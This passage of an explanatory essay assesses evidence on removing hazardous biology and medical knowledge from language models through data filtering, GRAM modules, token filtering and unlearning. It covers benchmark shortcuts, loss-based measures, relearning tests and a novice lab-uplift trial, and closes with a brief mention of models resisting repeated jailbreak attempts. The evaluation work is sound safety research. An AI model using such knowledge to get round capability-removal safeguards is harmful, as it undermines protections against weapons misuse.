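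They then made two repaired versions of the biology test. The first drops the 405 questions and keeps the other 868. The second never shows the model the options, so it leaves out 197 questions that make no sense without them, such as those with "all of the above" as an answer, and keeps the other 1,076. To score this version, the researchers measure the model's loss on each of the four answers, averaged over the answer's tokens so that length matters less, and count the answer with the lowest perplexity as the model's choice.

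| Questions | No filter | Weak filter | Strong filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,273 | 52.8% | 41.2% | 39.9% |
| The 405 that three models answered from the options alone | 73.3% | 56.8% | 49.1% |
| The other 868 | 43.2% | 33.9% | 34.7% |
| The 1,076 scored by perplexity | 36.3% | about 25% | about 25% |

Filtering removed about half of the model's margin over chance on the 868 questions and all of it on the perplexity test. But the perplexity test is harder even for models that have the knowledge. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 72.4 per cent on the full set and 46.3 per cent on the perplexity version. A model that has learned a fact may give the official answer a low probability because it gives other phrasings a higher one. Filtering may therefore have left some knowledge that the perplexity test is too insensitive to detect.

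The multiple-choice test, by contrast, probably overstates what models know. The 868 questions may still contain clues that the three models missed, and O'Brien and colleagues found two signs that test-taking skill was raising scores. When they altered their models' activations to bring out right answers, accuracy rose surprisingly far on multiple-choice questions but not on the perplexity test. Training filtered models on deliberately false biology documents, which should not teach correct facts, also often raised their scores. The researchers suspect that the documents made the models familiar enough with biological language to exploit clues in the answer options.

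Unfamiliarity with multiple-choice questions does not explain the effect of filtering. After further training on nearly 100,000 documents containing such questions, with the flagged subjects removed, the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one each improved by about two points on the 868 questions, so the gap between them stayed at almost ten points.

### How large is a cut of one third?

At Anthropic, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, also trained models from scratch with and without filtering. A classifier scored each document for harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the researchers removed those above a threshold. Accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent. They report this as a reduction of 33 per cent, because guessing alone would score 25:

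(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7 = 0.33.

Subtracting chance is reasonable, since no filter can stop a model from guessing. But it makes the result sensitive to small errors, because the whole effect is less than three points. Each accuracy has a reported margin of 0.4 points, so if both were off by that much in opposite directions, the reduction could be as small as 25 per cent or as large as 41 per cent.

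The calculation also treats all 8.7 points as hazardous knowledge. The next table shows what would follow, under two assumptions, if 4 of those points came from test-taking shortcuts. The figures for shortcuts are invented.

| | Before filtering | After, if shortcuts still work fully | After, if shortcuts weaken too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points above chance | 8.7 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| From shortcuts | 4.0 | 4.0 | 2.5 |
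| From knowledge | 4.7 | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Fall in the knowledge part | | 62% | 30% |

In the first case, shortcuts make both models look more knowledgeable than they are and hide nearly half of the filter's effect. In the second case, filtering would have lowered the score partly by making the model worse at using clues, so the true loss of knowledge would be slightly smaller than reported. The second case is realistic, because O'Brien and colleagues' filters also lowered accuracy on the 405 questions, by 17 to 24 points. Nobody can tell which case is closer to the truth without a version of the test that resists shortcuts.

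### Removal measured by loss

Small models often score close to chance on hazardous-knowledge questions even before researchers remove any knowledge, so these questions cannot show whether a removal method works. Several recent studies measure loss instead. Shilov and colleagues, for example, trained a 254-million-parameter model so that they could delete the part of the network that had learned biology, then compared it with models trained on filtered versions of Wikipedia.

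Raw losses are hard to compare, because lowering a loss from 10 to 9 takes far less training than lowering it from 3 to 2. Researchers therefore convert a loss into the amount of computation that an ordinary model would need to reach it. If an ordinary model's loss follows the power law αC^(−β), where C is computation and α and β are constants, then a model whose loss is k times as high has fallen back to a fraction

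k^(−1/β)

of the original computation. With an invented β of 0.05, a loss 10 per cent higher corresponds to 15 per cent of the computation, and a loss 56 per cent higher to about one part in 7,000. With β at 0.1, the same 56 per cent would correspond to only one part in 84. Dramatic ratios can therefore come from moderate differences in loss, and their size depends heavily on the slope of the curve.

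After deletion, the biology loss of Shilov and colleagues' model matched that of an ordinary model trained with about 1 per cent of the computation. The filtered models' biology loss matched that of ordinary models trained with 4 to 5 per cent. Deletion raised loss on general knowledge only as much as training with about 5 per cent less computation would have.

Their correction for superficially high loss makes the biology figure more credible. It adjusts each token's score by an amount that doesn't depend on context. If deletion has left the model giving a word like "enzyme" almost no probability in any context, the correction can restore the word to a sensible overall frequency, but it can't teach the model where the word belongs. Loss that remains high after the correction therefore reflects a failure to predict biology in context.

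The token-by-token check found that the increase was spread broadly across the biology text, which rules out one way the mean could mislead. The check does not show whether the model lost particular facts or only became worse at the style and vocabulary of biology.

Another useful check is how quickly a model relearns. Shilov and colleagues trained each model on a mixture of biology and other text until its biology loss fell to that of the unfiltered model.

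| Model | Biology tokens needed |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model after post-training unlearning (RMU) | 13 million |
| Filter that removed biology articles | 85 million |
| Filter that also removed related subjects | 92 million |
| Deletion of the biology parameters | 92 million |

Unlearning after training often only suppresses knowledge, and slow relearning is good evidence that deletion did more than that. However, the researchers also compared the model with a less thoroughly trained filtered model that had the same loss on general knowledge. The model's biology loss at first fell faster than the filtered model's, which they take as a sign that some of the removal was superficial. The test also ends when the model reaches a set loss, so it measures how quickly the model regains its ability to predict biology articles. The researchers acknowledge that this may not match its performance on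 tasks.

### Removal in larger models

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) introduces a related method called GRAM. For each sensitive subject, GRAM adds a small module to every layer and directs most of what the model learns about that subject into those modules. A developer can then switch the modules off for the public and on for trusted users. The researchers tested GRAM on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language.

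The experiments covered seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. At every size, a model with modules switched off had about the same loss on the missing subjects as a model trained on filtered data. The gap in loss between these models and an ordinary one widened as the models grew. The two largest sizes had only one training run each, so the trend is less certain there.

They speculate that the gap widens because small and large models improve for different reasons. In small models, most of the improvement on any subject comes from learning general features of language, so a small model that has never read a virology paper can predict one nearly as well as a small model that has read many. In larger models, more of the improvement comes from learning the subject itself. If this is right, a small model's low loss on virology text is weak evidence that it knows any virology,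 and loss becomes more informative about specialist knowledge as models grow.

Roland and colleagues also examined individual tokens and found that switching off a module raised the loss mainly on a small set of terms from its subject. This is more specific evidence than a rise in mean loss, because a model that had become worse at language in general would also do worse on ordinary words. To check for suppressed knowledge, they trained each model on about half a million tokens from each missing subject. GRAM stayed close to the filtered models, while an unlearning method applied after training lost most of its effect. The researchers note that an attacker with more data could recover more knowledge.

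Together these results support the claim that GRAM imitates a filtered model's ability to predict text, but they do not show that it removes the ability to do harm. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says that the evaluations measure next-token prediction rather than performance on real tasks, and that the company has not used the method in any Claude model.

### A slowdown of 7,000 times

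In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents, so they could remove a medical phrase from a news article and keep the rest. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and wanted to keep closely related subjects, including biology. A model trained on unfiltered data needed less than one 7,000th of the computation to match the loss on medical text of their largest filtered model, which had 1.8 billion parameters. For document filtering, the figure was about one 30th.

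The ratio describes a position on the ordinary model's learning curve, and its size depends on that curve's slope, so it does not mean that the filtered model knew one 7,000th as much medicine. It is also not directly comparable with GRAM's figures, because Rathi and Radford derived it from a series of ordinary models of different sizes, whereas Roland and colleagues used the learning curve of a single training run.

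Rathi and Radford also warn that loss is "privileged" in their experiment. In one version of the method, the model can still read medical tokens but is never trained to predict them. High loss on those tokens is almost a direct result of the procedure, just as low loss is after an edit. They therefore tested the largest models with questions.

The filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with little loss on other subjects. Document filtering also brought scores on these exams close to chance, although its slowdown was more than 200 times smaller. Once a score reaches chance, multiple-choice questions can't measure any further loss of knowledge.

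Open-ended questions distinguished the methods better. The researchers asked the models common health questions and had another language model grade the answers. Answers from models trained with token filtering were about ten times less likely to be correct than the ordinary model's, and one such model described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Document filtering had a milder effect. The token-filtered models were not much worse at following ordinary instructions, so the failures were mostly specific to medicine.

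This is the best-supported of the three removal claims because the results from loss, exams and open answers agree. That agreement is limited to the largest models, since the smaller ones were too weak to give useful results on questions. So the finding that filtering becomes more effective with scale depends on loss alone.

### From knowledge to capability

Even a sound test of knowledge does not show whether a model would help someone carry out a dangerous task. This is a practical form of the difference between knowing that and knowing how, but here the person doing the work must also understand and apply the model's advice.

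Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in a real laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone (76 people) or the internet and leading language models (77 people). Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks, including pipetting, cell culture and molecular cloning, that represented work an attacker might need to do. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

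Four people in the group with models (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the other group (6.6 per cent). The models had been chosen for their strong results on biology benchmarks, yet most novices with access to them did not complete the tasks. The models often gave wrong sequences and reagents for cloning, and beginners may not have been able to recognise the mistakes. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

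These results are weak evidence that the models gave no help. So few people finished that the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 19 and 40 per cent in the two groups. In a later analysis that combined the tasks, they estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62. The group with models was ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. In cell culture, 69 per cent of that group succeeded, against 55 per cent of the group without models.

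The trial could also understate the danger from someone more determined. Four in ten participants with access to models never uploaded an image for advice, and training in using the models lasted only four hours. More skilled users or later models might achieve more, and the researchers warn against treating their result as a worst case. But the trial also supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified some tasks, which made the work easier than it would be for a real attacker.

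A model that scores low on knowledge tests can also be dangerous. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. Their models, trained on data filtered to exclude such material, did well when the relevant abstract was in the prompt. A model that can search the web may therefore be able to use information it never learned. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person could search for it too, so the model may contribute little when the information is easy to find and understand. It could contribute more when the user would struggle to interpret a paper alone.

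Whether a model shares what it knows also depends on its safeguards. In *FUSE*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 12 commercial models on chemical and biological hazards and found that models with similar knowledge scores differed markedly in how well they resisted repeated attempts to get harmful answers.
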